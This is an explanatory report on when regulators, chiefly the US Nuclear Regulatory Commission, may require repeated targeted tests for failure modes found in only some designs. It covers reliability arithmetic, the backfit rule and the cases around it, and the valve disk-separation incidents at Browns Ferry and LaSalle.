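# Whether regulators can mandate repeated targeted testing for failure modes seen in only some designs

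## The question and the arithmetic of testing for rare failures

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, medical devices and other hazardous products make companies keep testing equipment after its design is approved, because some faults develop or come to light only after years of use. Disputes arise when a fault turns up in a few units of one design and the regulator wants companies to test for it repeatedly for years, sometimes on every design. The companies answer that the fault is rare, their equipment has a good record and the tests are expensive. In October 2022, for instance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept a requirement to test certain plant valves every two years but allowed 12 years between tests for valves whose internal disk is not susceptible to coming off its stem, after commenters had called the test a significant burden.

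Such disputes tend to conflate three questions: whether the regulator may order the test at all, which designs must undergo it, and how often. The first is mostly a legal question. The other two are largely questions of engineering and statistics, but they affect the first, because a regulator that must weigh costs against benefits needs to know how often the designs covered by its order fail.

### Terms

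A failure mode is a particular way something can fail, such as a disk coming off a valve stem or a motor burning out. It is design-specific if it has occurred, or is physically possible, in only some of the designs in use. A design is susceptible if it has the feature that makes the failure mode possible.

Many of the failure modes in dispute are latent, meaning they stay hidden until someone tests the part or needs it. A seized backup pump looks like a working one until someone starts it. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), American regulations did not require inspections for significant latent failures in airliners, though the industry carried them out in practice.

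A targeted test is designed to reveal a single failure mode rather than to check general performance. The test interval is the longest time or amount of use that the rules allow between tests of the same unit. A licensee is a company that operates under a regulator's licence. Operating experience is the record of use and failures that companies and regulators cite as evidence of reliability. In US nuclear regulation, a backfit is a new or changed requirement that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already approved, and adequate protection is the level of safety that the law requires regardless of cost. For AI systems, re-evaluation means testing a system again after release because of an incident, a change or a set date.

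### One bad design in a good record

Suppose an industry has 10,000 units of some safety part in service, including 500 of design D. In one year five units fail, all of design D. The failure rate for design D is five in 500, or 0.01 per unit per year. That is 20 times the pooled rate for all designs, five in 10,000 or 0.0005, which is also correct and which a company defending the record can report. A plant with 20 units of design D should expect a failure about every five years, but someone using the pooled rate would expect one a century.

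Luck is not a serious explanation for all five failures landing in D. If every unit were equally likely to fail, the chance of all five falling among those 500 units would be 0.05 to the fifth power, about one in 3.2 million. This figure is a little unfair to the companies, because the regulator picked out D after seeing where the failures fell. But if the industry uses 20 designs with 500 units each, the chance that all five fall in the same design, whichever one it is, is still only about one in 160,000. With only two failures, that chance would be one in 20, and the companies could reasonably suspect a coincidence unless an engineer could point to the feature of D that causes the trouble.

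Five failures also leave D's true rate quite uncertain. The usual 95% interval for a count of five is about 1.6 to 11.7, so D's rate could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.023 a year.

### What no failures in 9,500 units can show

The other 9,500 units had no failures, but their true failure rate may still be above zero. Surgeons have made the mistake of assuming a zero rate for new operations, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offered them a correction that the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If the true chance of an event is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n. This is the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, known as the "rule of three".

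The approximation is good for n above 30 and tolerable below that. At n = 20 it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a patient losing a limb or dying from a major blood vessel injury. The upper bound ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

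For the 9,500 units, the bound is 3/9,500, or about 0.0003 a year. D's estimated rate is more than 30 times that, and even the low end of D's range is about 10 times that. This compares an ordinary estimate for one design with a worst case for the others, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods in this way can make comparisons incoherent. The mixing is harmless here because it makes the gap between D and the rest look smaller than it probably is.

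By the same rule, a design needs 6,000 unit-years without a failure to show, from its own record alone, that its rate is no worse than 0.0005. A design with 500 units would take 12 years to accumulate that record. Owners of an uncommon design will therefore want to use the operating experience of other designs, which is sound only if the designs are alike in whatever feature matters for the failure mode.

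For latent failures, the n in 3/n counts only the occasions on which a failure would have shown itself, so a unit that nobody tested or needed during the year adds nothing to it. If companies had tested only 950 of the other 9,500 units, and nobody had needed the rest, the bound from the clean record would be 3/950, or about 0.003, which is ten times the bound calculated from all 9,500.

The figure of 0.0003 a year is only an upper limit on the failure rate of the other designs. Where a design physically lacks the feature that causes the failure, an engineer may have good reason to put the rate far below any limit the record could establish.

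### Hidden failures and the test interval

A latent failure does its damage by lying in wait, so the quantity of interest is unavailability: the fraction of time during which the part would not work if someone needed it. Call the failure rate λ and the test interval T. Right after a test (and a repair, if the test found a fault) the part works. After a time s the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λs), which is close to λs as long as λs is small. The unavailability therefore climbs in almost a straight line from zero to λT just before the next test, and then drops back to zero. Its average is half the peak:

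average unavailability ≈ λT/2

*Unavailability Modeling and Analysis of Redundant Safety Systems* (1979), by Jussi Vaurio and Dominic Sciaudone of Argonne National Laboratory, gives the exact average unavailability of a part with only random failures as 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

For design D, with λ = 0.01 a year, a two-year test interval gives an unavailability of 0.01, and a 12-year interval gives 0.06 (0.058 by the exact formula). Of the 500 D's in service, about five are therefore dead at any moment under the two-year schedule and about 30 under the 12-year schedule, and nobody knows which ones. For the other designs, a 12-year interval gives an unavailability of only 0.0019 even at their ceiling rate, about a fifth of D's unavailability under the two-year schedule.

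How alarming 0.06 is depends on what the part does. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992) multiplies λT/2 by the increase in the frequency of reactor core damage when the part is down. Even a very unreliable part may not be worth testing often if losing it hardly affects that frequency.

The test interval matters more when there is a backup. Suppose a system has two D's and needs only one to work. If they fail independently and technicians test both at the same time, the average chance that both have failed is λ²T²/3. Lengthening the interval from two years to 12 multiplies this chance by 36, from about 0.0001 to about 0.005, rather than by six as with a single D. Testing them alternately, half an interval apart, lowers the average by three eighths, to 5λ²T²/24, with no extra tests. But two parts that share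 a design flaw may well not fail independently, and then the backup helps less than these figures suggest. Such combinations were a main focus of the FAA rule, which limits the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay latent for more than one flight.

### The best interval when tests have a cost

If tests were free, instant and harmless, the best interval would be zero, as Vaurio and Sciaudone point out: a part under continual test is always available. Real tests often take the part out of service. Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, worked out the trade-off for nuclear plants. If each test disables the part for a time q, then it loses a fraction q/T of its time to testing, and

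total unavailability ≈ λT/2 + q/T

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative, λ/2 − q/T², to zero gives the lowest point:

best T = √(2q/λ)

At that interval the two terms are equal, so the part loses as much time to tests as to hidden failures. The interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so a design that fails 100 times as often needs tests 10 times as often.

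In the invented fleet, each test takes the unit out of service for a thousandth of a year, or just under nine hours. The best test interval is then 0.45 years (a little over five months) for D and about two and a half years for the other designs at their ceiling rate. The table gives each group's total unavailability on several schedules.

| Test interval | Design D | Other designs, at their ceiling rate |
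| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 years | 0.0045 | 0.0023 |
| 2 years | 0.0105 | 0.0008 |
| 2.5 years | 0.0129 | 0.0008 |
| 12 years | 0.0601 | 0.0020 |

A regulator who put the pooled rate of 0.0005 into the formula would get two years and might require that interval for every design. It suits the other designs almost perfectly but makes D unavailable more than twice as much as necessary. Holding every design to D's best interval would nearly triple the unavailability of the other 9,500 units, with the whole increase coming from time spent on tests that find almost nothing. Across the whole fleet, a uniform two-year rule leaves about 13 units out of action at any moment, and a uniform 0.45-year rule about 24. Giving each group its own best interval leaves about 10 out of action and takes slightly fewer tests than the two-year rule, roughly 4,900 a year against 5,000.

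So there is a safety argument for sorting designs by susceptibility, as well as a financial one, but it does not by itself justify a 12-year test interval. On downtime alone, 12 years would be the best interval only if the failure rate were near 0.000014 a year, and the 9,500 units would need about 23 years without a failure for their record to demonstrate that rate. An interval that long has to be justified by an engineering case that the failure cannot happen, or by costs other than downtime.

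The same formula can include money. If a test costs c dollars and a year without the part's protection causes K dollars of expected harm, the yearly cost is c/T + KλT/2, which is lowest at T = √(2c/(Kλ)). If a test costs $10,000, a two-year interval is cheapest for D when K is $500,000, but for the other designs only when K is about $16 million. The harm needed to justify that interval is therefore some 30 times greater for the designs without the fault, so companies have a much stronger complaint about the burden of testing those designs than of testing D. A single figure for the rule's cost to the industry would hide this difference.

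The best interval need not be known precisely, because doubling or halving it raises unavailability by only 25%. In one of the cases that Lofgren and colleagues tabulate, the best interval is 447 hours, and anything from 287 to 697 hours stays within 10% of the minimum. This tolerance also helps when the failure rate is uncertain. In another of their cases, engineers know the rate only to within a factor of three either way, which puts the best interval somewhere between 894 and 2,828 hours. Lofgren and colleagues conclude that testing every month or two is about right and that testing once a year is not. D's rate, after five failures, is uncertain by a similar amount. Its best interval could be three and a half months or more than nine, but either is well short of two years. On these grounds, it is worth arguing over whether to test every two years or every 12 years, but hardly worth arguing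 over whether to test every 18 months or every two years.

### Tests that do harm

Kim and colleagues list three ways a test in a nuclear plant can reduce safety, besides taking equipment out of service: it can trigger a reactor shutdown, it can wear out the equipment, and technicians can fail to put everything back as it was. In pressurized water reactors, for example, operators test the main steam isolation valves while the reactor is running by closing them about a tenth of the way. An operator error or a fault in the test equipment can close a valve completely, which removes part of the plant's cooling and may force a shutdown. Kim and colleagues consider a test worthwhile if the risk it detects exceeds the risk it causes.

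These harms affect the best test interval differently. Needless shutdowns, like downtime, favour longer intervals because each test can cause one. But if a fraction h of tests involve a mistake that leaves the part dead until the next test, the part is dead for about a fraction h of all intervals, however long they are, and unavailability rises by h. Lofgren and colleagues note that test-caused failures do not change the best interval if their probability does not depend on the interval's length.

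Mistakes can still determine whether testing is worthwhile at all. If h is one in 100, regular testing adds 0.01 to every design's unavailability. Testing is still worthwhile for D, because 40 years without any test would give an average unavailability of about 0.18. The other designs would be safer untested, because their average unavailability over the same 40 years would be at most 0.006, which is less than the mistakes alone would add. Mistakes can also undo the benefit of a backup, as when an operator closes two redundant valves for a test and forgets to reopen either, leaving both disabled.

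Suppose the wear from each test adds a small amount b to the chance that the part fails when next needed, and that these additions accumulate. After t years the part has been tested t/T times, so its chance of failure has risen by bt/T. This increase acts like extra downtime and raises the best interval to √(2(q + bt)/λ). If b is one in 10,000, a D that has served 20 years should be tested about every nine months instead of every five.

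### Where the formulas stop working

This arithmetic assumes a constant failure rate, but parts that crack or corrode become likelier to fail as they age. If D's five failures were all in units more than 15 years old, then 0.01 is too high for the young units and too low for the old ones, and a sensible rule would start the tests late and then repeat them often. The pooling problem can also occur within D. If all five failures came from one faulty batch of 50, the batch has a rate of 0.1 a year, and on a 12-year interval about 42% of its units would be dead at any given moment. Software also fits the assumption badly. Copies of one release do not age, but they share its faults, and their behaviour can change on the day the developer changes the software, so a calendar interval may be the wrong way to schedule tests.

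The formulas also assume that the test always finds an existing fault. *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval* treats a missed fault as a separate kind of error from leaving a good system in a bad state. If a test finds an existing fault with probability d, the fault lasts half an interval on average before the first test, plus one more interval for every miss, so the average unavailability from hidden failures becomes λT(1/d − 1/2). If the test catches only half of all faults, this unavailability for D on a two-year schedule rises from 0.01 to 0.03, and the best interval falls from about five months to about three.

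This assumes that each test is a fresh chance to catch the fault. But a general check may be unable to detect a particular failure mode. Running it monthly instead of every 12 years will then still find none of the units that have failed that way, and only a targeted test will find them.

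## The backfit rule: when the US nuclear regulator must weigh cost

Whether the NRC must justify the cost of a repeated test depends largely on whether the test is new. If a plant's licence or the regulations already require the test, the agency can enforce it without that justification. If the test is new, the NRC usually must show that it would substantially improve safety and justify its cost. This distinction comes from the backfit rule, section 50.109 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the NRC adopted in 1985 and reissued in 1988.

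### What counts as a backfit

*Backfitting*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), defines a backfit as a change or addition to a plant's equipment or design, or to the procedures or organization needed to run it. The change must result from a new or amended regulation, or from an NRC staff position that interprets an existing regulation differently than before. It must also come after a cut-off date, which for an operating plant is the date of its operating licence.

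A repeated test is a procedure, so an order to begin one can be a backfit even if nobody alters the part itself. The rule also applies when the staff reinterprets a regulation to require more than they previously thought it did, even if its wording hasn't changed.

When a licensee asks for an approval, the NRC can also make the approval conditional on a new requirement the licensee did not request. NRC guidance calls this "forward fitting." A separate regulation obliges licensees to answer the agency's requests for information, so the NRC could ask which plants have a suspect design before ordering any tests.

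### Two hurdles for a new requirement

For an ordinary backfit, the NRC must produce a documented analysis and find that the backfit would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs "for that facility". The rule lists nine factors to consider as appropriate, including the change in the public's risk from a release of radioactive material, the radiation dose to workers, the cost of downtime and the safety effects of added complexity. Another factor is differences in the type, design or age of facilities, which gives the NRC good reason to analyse susceptible designs separately.

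A cheap test with a modest benefit can fail this standard even if the benefit exceeds the cost. For facilities that handle nuclear fuel, the Commission (the appointed members who head the NRC) first favoured a cost-benefit test without the word "substantial", because it thought modest gains at minimal cost could be worthwhile. A few years later it approved a rule that included the word. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, described this history in its comments on the NRC's cost guidance, and the NRC published those comments with its replies.

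The regulator also screens new safety requirements for plants in general by checking whether the remaining risk is already acceptably low. This screening can eliminate a proposal whose benefits would exceed its costs.

The invented fleet from the previous section shows how much the analysis depends on the failure rate used. Suppose each plant has one of the parts, losing it raises the yearly chance of reactor core damage by one in 10,000, and core damage would cost $100 billion. Shortening the test interval from 12 years to two cuts design D's unavailability by about 0.05. That lowers the yearly chance of core damage by about five in a million, which is worth about $500,000 a year. If a test costs $100,000, the additional testing costs about $42,000 a year.

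For the other designs, the same change is worth at most about $16,000 a year, which does not justify the cost. An analyst who used the pooled failure rate, as the company prefers, would get $25,000 and reject the test for every design. That would include D, which has the fault and for which the test is worth 12 times its cost. Even with the right failure rate, the NRC would have to argue that five in a million is a substantial increase in protection.

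### Why cost cannot enter adequate protection

The NRC does not need this analysis if a backfit is necessary for adequate protection, defines or redefines what level of protection is adequate, or brings a plant into compliance with existing requirements or the licensee's written commitments. Under NRC guidance, these measures are still backfits and need a documented evaluation explaining why the exception applies. In an emergency, the evaluation can come after the order. If a backfit is necessary for adequate protection, the NRC must impose it.

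The 1985 version of the rule was much less clear about this. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged it, and in 1987 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit vacated it because its wording left room for cost in decisions about adequate protection. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, the court held that the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection and does not let it consider cost in deciding what that takes. The Act also allows the NRC to reduce danger further, and the court held that the agency may consider cost when it does so. The court rejected the Union's position that cost should be excluded from both decisions.

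The NRC reissued the rule in June 1988 with explicit exceptions for adequate protection. The Union sued again, partly because the agency had still not defined the term. In 1989 the same court upheld the new version and ruled that the NRC could judge adequate protection case by case, without a general definition.

The Union's worry still has some force. An agency that dislikes the cost of a measure can classify it as an improvement beyond adequate protection, and no published number can prove that classification wrong. But the vagueness also limits the NRC, because the agency presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations is adequately protected, and anyone who wants more must overcome that presumption. NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* describes such a dispute over a rule on severe accidents. The agency had proposed requiring plants to be able to assess radiation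 doses from several sources at once, and had justified this as necessary for adequate protection. A commenter objected that the NRC had not overcome the presumption and so had to do a full backfit analysis. The agency removed the requirement from the rule.

It will often be hard for a regulator to argue that adequate protection requires testing for a latent fault in a few units of one design, especially if the plant has a backup. The compliance exception is therefore attractive to a regulator who wants to require a test without a long argument about its cost.

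### Byron and Braidwood: a mistake or a change of mind?

In October 2015, NRC staff invoked the compliance exception against Exelon, which operated the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois. The dispute concerned the safety valves on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. If emergency pumps start by mistake, they can fill the tank and push water through the valves, which are meant mainly for steam. A valve might then stick open, turning a minor event into a loss of reactor coolant.

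The staff told Exelon that its safety analyses did not adequately rule this out, that the plants therefore did not comply with NRC design requirements or their own licensing basis, and that the company had to correct the problem. The NRC had accepted Exelon's treatment of the valves in 2001, when it approved a power increase, and again in 2004. The staff now considered those approvals errors.

Exelon answered that the earlier reviewers had known water could pass through the valves and had accepted the company's evidence that the valves would close again. It argued that requiring stronger proof now would be a new staff position, so the NRC had to show that the requirement met the ordinary test for a backfit.

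The office that had imposed the backfit rejected Exelon's first appeal in May 2016, and the company then appealed to the NRC's executive director for operations, who appointed a panel to review the case. The panel relied on the Commission's explanation of the 1985 rule, which reserved the compliance exception for plants that fail to meet known and established standards because of an omission or a mistake of fact. A new or modified interpretation of a standard did not qualify. The panel found that the earlier reviewers had made a reasoned engineering judgement, and that no established standard at the time had required the kind of valve qualification the staff now demanded. The executive director granted the appeal in September 2016.

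The decision required the NRC to justify further work on the valves, though it did not settle whether they would close. It also made it much harder for the NRC to present a change of opinion as enforcement of an existing requirement. By the same reasoning, a licensee has a strong objection if the NRC approved its test programme after considering the failure mode and later wants a tougher test. The objection is weaker if an established standard already required the licensee to verify that the part works and the approved test turns out to be incapable of doing so. The NRC can then argue that it is enforcing an existing duty, and it did maintain that its condition on valves with detachable disks was not a backfit.

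The classification matters because the NRC does not have to do a cost-benefit analysis when an exception applies. In its comments on the cost guidance, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the agency to state that its backfitting rules require such an analysis, and the NRC refused, partly for this reason. Cost can still affect the choice of method. If several methods would achieve compliance or adequate protection, the licensee can ordinarily choose among them, so the owner of a suspect valve might replace it rather than test it for decades. If the NRC has to prescribe one method, it may consider cost as long as the method achieves the objective.

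### Engineering codes that change by themselves

Many nuclear tests come from engineering societies rather than the NRC. Section 50.55a of the regulations makes codes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) binding, often with conditions the NRC adds. Licensees must periodically move their test and inspection programmes to a newer edition, traditionally every ten years.

The NRC generally does not treat these updates as backfits. It reasons that section 50.55a has required periodic updating for decades, so a licensee knew when it got its licence that the tests would change. But the agency may treat a code change as a backfit if it requires plants to adopt the change ahead of the normal schedule, or if it adds a condition that departs substantially from both the existing requirement and the new code.

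The NRC's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers Codes and Code Cases* (2017) shows how the agency and the industry bargain over such conditions. In one dispute over an ultrasonic method for finding flaws in cast stainless steel pipes, the NRC wanted inspectors to record the probe's position along with its signals. Commenters objected that walls and pipe supports sometimes make this impossible, but the NRC kept the condition because it had no confidence in inspections without these records. It dropped a limit on the probe's frequency after commenters pointed to research in which higher frequencies had found flaws in thinner pipes.

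The NRC had also asked whether to make the whole method mandatory, and decided against it at that time. The 2015 edition of the ASME code already included the method, and the industry was working to make it compulsory. A test that becomes compulsory through the code can reach every plant in a routine update, without the NRC ever having to show that it brings a substantial increase in protection. The same test can therefore face quite different legal hurdles depending on who proposes it first. Companies help write the codes, which may make this arrangement easier for them to accept.

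### Stable requirements and the price of rare failures

In its guidance, the NRC defends the backfitting process as a source of discipline, predictability and good use of resources. Predictability mattered at Byron and Braidwood, where Exelon had relied on two approvals. Without the rule, later reviewers could have reopened them without showing that the change was worthwhile. Limits on new requirements can also help safety directly, because engineers have more time for parts that can fail in the relevant way if they don't have to work on parts that cannot. An analysis that must count costs and benefits plant by plant is also likely to show when a test makes sense for only one design.

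The benefit of preventing a rare accident is hard to estimate because it is the product of several small and uncertain numbers. In the invented example, the test for design D is worth $500,000 a year if core damage costs $100 billion. If core damage costs $5 billion, the test is worth $25,000 a year, less than the cost of the additional testing. Its value also falls to $25,000 if the cost of core damage stays at $100 billion but losing the part raises the chance of core damage by one in 200,000 rather than one in 10,000. That increase in risk is estimated with a model, and core damage accidents are too rare to check the estimate closely.

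The NRC may also consider benefits that it cannot quantify, but this makes the outcome depend heavily on who decides. In its draft cost guidance, the agency acknowledged that the decision-maker's experience would "strongly influence" the weight of such factors. The Nuclear Energy Institute fairly complained that companies could not tell from this how the NRC would actually treat them. Supporters of more testing could fairly make the same complaint.

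Tests for latent failures are also hard to justify because the NRC needs a failure rate, which it may be able to get only by testing. The agency can ask licensees for their records, but these help only if they contain relevant data. A single round of tests could supply the missing data and would cost far less than a permanent schedule, although ordering it could itself be a backfit.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

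On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them, according to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In March 2026, officials said they were on course to meet the final deadline of November 23, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

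The order told the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun. The NRC unveiled its response, set out in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, in July 2026. The new thresholds would cover reactors that rely on a certified design or a manufacturing licence under parts 52 and 53 of the regulations, which have their own equivalents of the backfit rule. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains that the NRC would also stop using increased standardization as a criterion for changing a certified design.

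Another part of the July proposal, which could matter more for tests at existing plants, would let licensees ask for alternatives to all requirements in section 50.55a. They can already do so for many of them. A licensee must show either that its alternative provides acceptable quality and safety or that the requirement causes hardship without a compensating gain. A licensee whose plant design lacks the relevant fault could make either argument against a uniform test.

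The proposal closest to the backfit rule came in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that it aims, among other things, to update how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities, which is the subject of section 50.109. It would also revise defect reporting and cut routine reporting and recordkeeping. Depending on the details, the NRC could have less of the operating experience it needs to justify a targeted test.

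Neither proposal seems to have become final by late October, when the NRC issued a rule on reusing data from government reactor projects. The NRC called that rule the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. A final rule on licensing hearings followed on November 3. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) described it as a significant step in the overhaul. As of July 2026, section 50.109 still contained the substantial-increase and cost requirements and the exceptions for compliance and adequate protection. These provisions appear to remain in force in December 2026, and the September proposal appears to be still pending.

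## Nuclear valves whose disks came off their stems

The dispute over testing nuclear valves began with a weakness in how plants tell whether a valve is open. In a motor-operated valve, an electric motor raises and lowers a metal stem, and a disk at the end of the stem blocks the flow or lets it through. Switches driven by the movement of the motor and stem turn on an "open" or "closed" light in the control room, but nothing senses the disk. If the disk comes off, the stem rises without it and the "open" light comes on, even though the disk may still be wedged in its seat, blocking the flow. A technician standing beside the valve wouldn't notice either, because the stem moves normally and the disk is hidden inside.

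### Browns Ferry, October 2010

On October 23, 2010, while Unit 1 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was shut down for refuelling, operators started a pump to cool the fuel, which keeps giving off heat after shutdown, through one of two loops. Indicator lights showed that the loop's injection valve was open, but no water reached the reactor. The operators stopped the pump after 110 seconds and switched to the other loop about 15 minutes later. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), found the valve's disk jammed in its seat. Mechanics had to heat the valve body and use hydraulic jacks to remove the disk.

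TVA's *Licensee Event Report 50-259/2010-003, Revision 2* (2012) traces the failure to the skirt, a part that screws into the back of the disk and holds it to the stem. The skirt's threads had been undersized since the valve was installed in 1968 or 1969. In 1983 TVA fitted a new disk to the old skirt to reduce vibration, but did not measure the threads. The threads failed during a routine test, when pressure trapped between this valve and the adjacent one held the disk down while the motor pulled the stem up. Threads of the specified size would have withstood that load.

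Accounts differ on how long the valve had been broken. The NRC (2011) said the valve had last definitely worked on March 12, 2009, when operators put the loop into service. TVA gives March 13, the day operators closed the valve again. But TVA concluded that the disk had come off before November 2008, and the NRC found evidence of this in a test done on October 31, 2008. These dates are compatible if the loose disk still let water through in March 2009 and jammed only after operators closed the valve. The disk was therefore loose for at least two years, give or take a week, and blocked the flow for at most a little over 19 months.

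This valve would have passed a test that checked only for flow in March 2009, when its disk had already come off its stem. The next such test might well not have happened until the refuelling shutdown of October 2010, when operators discovered the fault anyway. The October 2008 test, which recorded the motor's electrical current, produced evidence of the fault, but TVA missed it. NRC's *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011) states that TVA's procedure had no adequate criteria for deciding whether a valve had passed.

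TVA had also left the valve out of its stricter programme for motor-operated valves because it classed the valve as "passive", meaning it did not have to move to do its safety job. But operators would have needed to close it for some kinds of cooling after an accident, and TVA later accepted that it had misapplied the criteria.

### The red finding and TVA's appeal

In May 2011 the NRC rated the failure "red", the most serious of its four grades, which meant the plant would be inspected much more. Nobody had been in danger, but the agency concluded that the fault could have led to core damage if an accident had involved a series of other unlikely events. TVA had first estimated the significance as low to moderate, but it had left out fire. In some fires affecting the other loop, the plant's emergency plan depended on the loop with the broken valve.

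TVA argued that the valve would still have opened and supplied water. Its later tests and analysis indicated that pressure and vibration would have freed the disk within seven minutes, soon enough to satisfy the fire rules. The NRC had already rejected the argument that the valve would have opened, and it did not change its rating.

TVA appealed on June 8, 2011, disputing that its testing programme was inadequate. The NRC replied that the appeal did not meet its criteria but ordered an independent review, and it issued a final rejection on August 16.

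However, the agency changed part of its reasoning. In May it had blamed TVA for failing to follow the engineering code's testing requirements. In August it instead cited a broader failure to maintain adequate programmes for motor-operated valves, and said that the code's requirement on disk position "warrants additional clarification due to the diversity of views" among its own staff and industry experts. But six years later, the NRC told the industry that this requirement had always existed.

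### A different defect in Anchor/Darling valves

Browns Ferry had trouble with another design, the Anchor/Darling double-disc gate valve, which closes a pipe with a pair of disks and a wedge between them. The stem screws into the upper part of the wedge, and a pin goes through the joint. The pin carries almost no load if the factory tightens the joint properly, but otherwise the pin can break and the stem can work loose from the wedge.

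Pins failed in valves of this type at Browns Ferry in 2001, 2008 and 2012. In early 2013 TVA and the manufacturer, Flowserve, notified the NRC of the defect. Flowserve warned that no test from outside the valve could show whether the factory had tightened the joint enough.

American plants had thousands of these valves in safety-related service. A group of companies that run boiling water reactors decided that opening all the valves quickly would cost too much, expose workers to too much radiation and keep safety systems out of service, so it recommended starting with those at greatest risk. *Recommendations to Resolve Flowserve 10CFR Part 21 Notification Affecting Anchor Darling Double* (Neckowicz, Trappett and Smith, 2017) reports that plants opened 26 valves between 2013 and 2016 and found loose joints in 24. It also reports that in December 2016 the group still allowed up to six years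 for repairs, largely because no stem had come off its wedge in service.

That reassurance was based on about three years of experience. The same report describes separations at LaSalle in Illinois in 1993 and at Surry in Virginia in 1999 and 2011. On February 11, 2017, two months after the group set its six-year limit, another separation was discovered at LaSalle. Workers were filling an emergency cooling system when they found that a valve indicating "open" was blocking the line. The company had identified it as one of 22 potentially susceptible valves at LaSalle and had been monitoring them since 2013.

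That monitoring had produced warnings in 2015, when the valve's stem turned 10 degrees at the start of its stroke, the most the guidance then allowed, and measurements of the force on the stem looked abnormal. Engineers did not connect these signs with a failing joint. The group cut the rotation limit to five degrees, but the identical valve on LaSalle's other reactor then passed both the rotation check and the force test in June 2017. When workers took it apart, they found that its pin had broken. At the Columbia plant, another valve passed a rotation check in December 2016 but failed one the following May, when its stem turned about 60 degrees and its pin was found broken.

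So a valve with a damaged joint can pass the test, and even a correct result can be out of date within months. Neckowicz and colleagues reasonably treat these tests as a stopgap until the owner repairs the valve or shows by analysis that the pin is strong enough.

Repairs have caused new problems. In March 2024 TVA found that the stem of an Anchor/Darling valve on Browns Ferry Unit 3 had fractured inside the wedge. After the 2001 failure, TVA had assumed "with reasonable assurance" that the factory had tightened this valve correctly. TVA's *10 CFR 21 Notification* (2025) attributes the fracture to a badly fitting joint that bent the stem, and gives embrittlement of the steel at high temperature as another possible factor. It lists six valves of the same size and type at the plant.

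TVA's *Final Evaluation of 10 CFR 21 Notification* (2026), sent in May, defines the suspect group differently, as hot-running valves with the same stem steel whose joints were tightened to a higher value after the 2013 warning. Browns Ferry has 18 of them. TVA now passes on a recommendation to tighten the joints with less force and proposes a different stem material. The remedy for loose joints may therefore have helped to break a stem. A list of susceptible valves can change considerably in a decade, even for a design that engineers watch closely.

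### What the 2017 condition requires

Before 2017, the ASME code required someone to observe the valve locally at least every two years and confirm that its remote position lights were accurate. This observation "should" be supplemented by other evidence, such as flow readings, "where practicable". If local observation was not possible, other evidence was required.

This may already have required a check on the disk, depending on what "local observation" means. If watching the stem is enough, local observation is possible for many valves and the flow reading is only a recommendation. If someone has to see the disk, which the code calls the obturator, local observation is hardly ever possible, so other evidence is compulsory.

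In 2017 the NRC settled the matter by adding a condition to its regulations, in section 50.55a(b)(3)(xi). Licensees must supplement the lights with "other indications, such as flow meters or other suitable instrumentation", to give assurance of the disk's position. They may use pressure tests, leak tests or diagnostic equipment, depending on the valve and how it can fail. The condition applied to each plant once the plant adopted the 2012 or a later edition of the code in its periodic update, so some plants had years to prepare.

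### The industry's objections

**The failure is rare.** Commenters cited a study of 30 years of failures in motor-operated valves, which found that a disk separated from its stem about once a year across the industry. They added that no study had shown any safety benefit from the extra testing. The NRC did not dispute the figure. It replied that the code already required position checks every two years and that the agency was reminding licensees of this.

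The NRC gave a legal answer to a question about risk. It could have pointed out that a count of known failures is weak evidence about valves that nobody has tested properly, or that one failure a year might come from a small group of valves. It could also have argued that the consequences at Browns Ferry justified looking for a rare fault. In its reply, the NRC gave no reason to test a sturdy valve as often as a suspect one.

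**Plants find most separations without targeted testing.** According to the same study, normal plant procedures had revealed 80–90% of separations at or near the time of failure. This is plausible, since the LaSalle valve's failure was discovered during the same shutdown in which it occurred, and the falling disks at Surry cut the flow of coolant and triggered automatic reactor shutdowns.

That still leaves the 10–20% of failures that went unnoticed for a while, or one every five to ten years. Targeted tests are meant to catch these failures, which include the one at Browns Ferry. In reply to a related comment, the NRC said that licensees could count evidence from normal operations towards the required check. If a pump run already proves that a valve is open, the plant can record that result instead of arranging another test. This is a better answer than the NRC's reply on rarity, because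 it reduces the work on valves whose failures would be obvious and leaves more time for the others. But it helps less with a valve that normal operations show in only one position.

Commenters objected that there were too many valves to check. One plant had 214 components that needed checking in both the open and closed positions, for a total of 428 positions every two years. Commenters expected months of work to choose methods, rewrite procedures and apply for exceptions. Another comment gave an estimate of more than 12 months of preparation per reactor, plus six to 12 months to validate the new tests.

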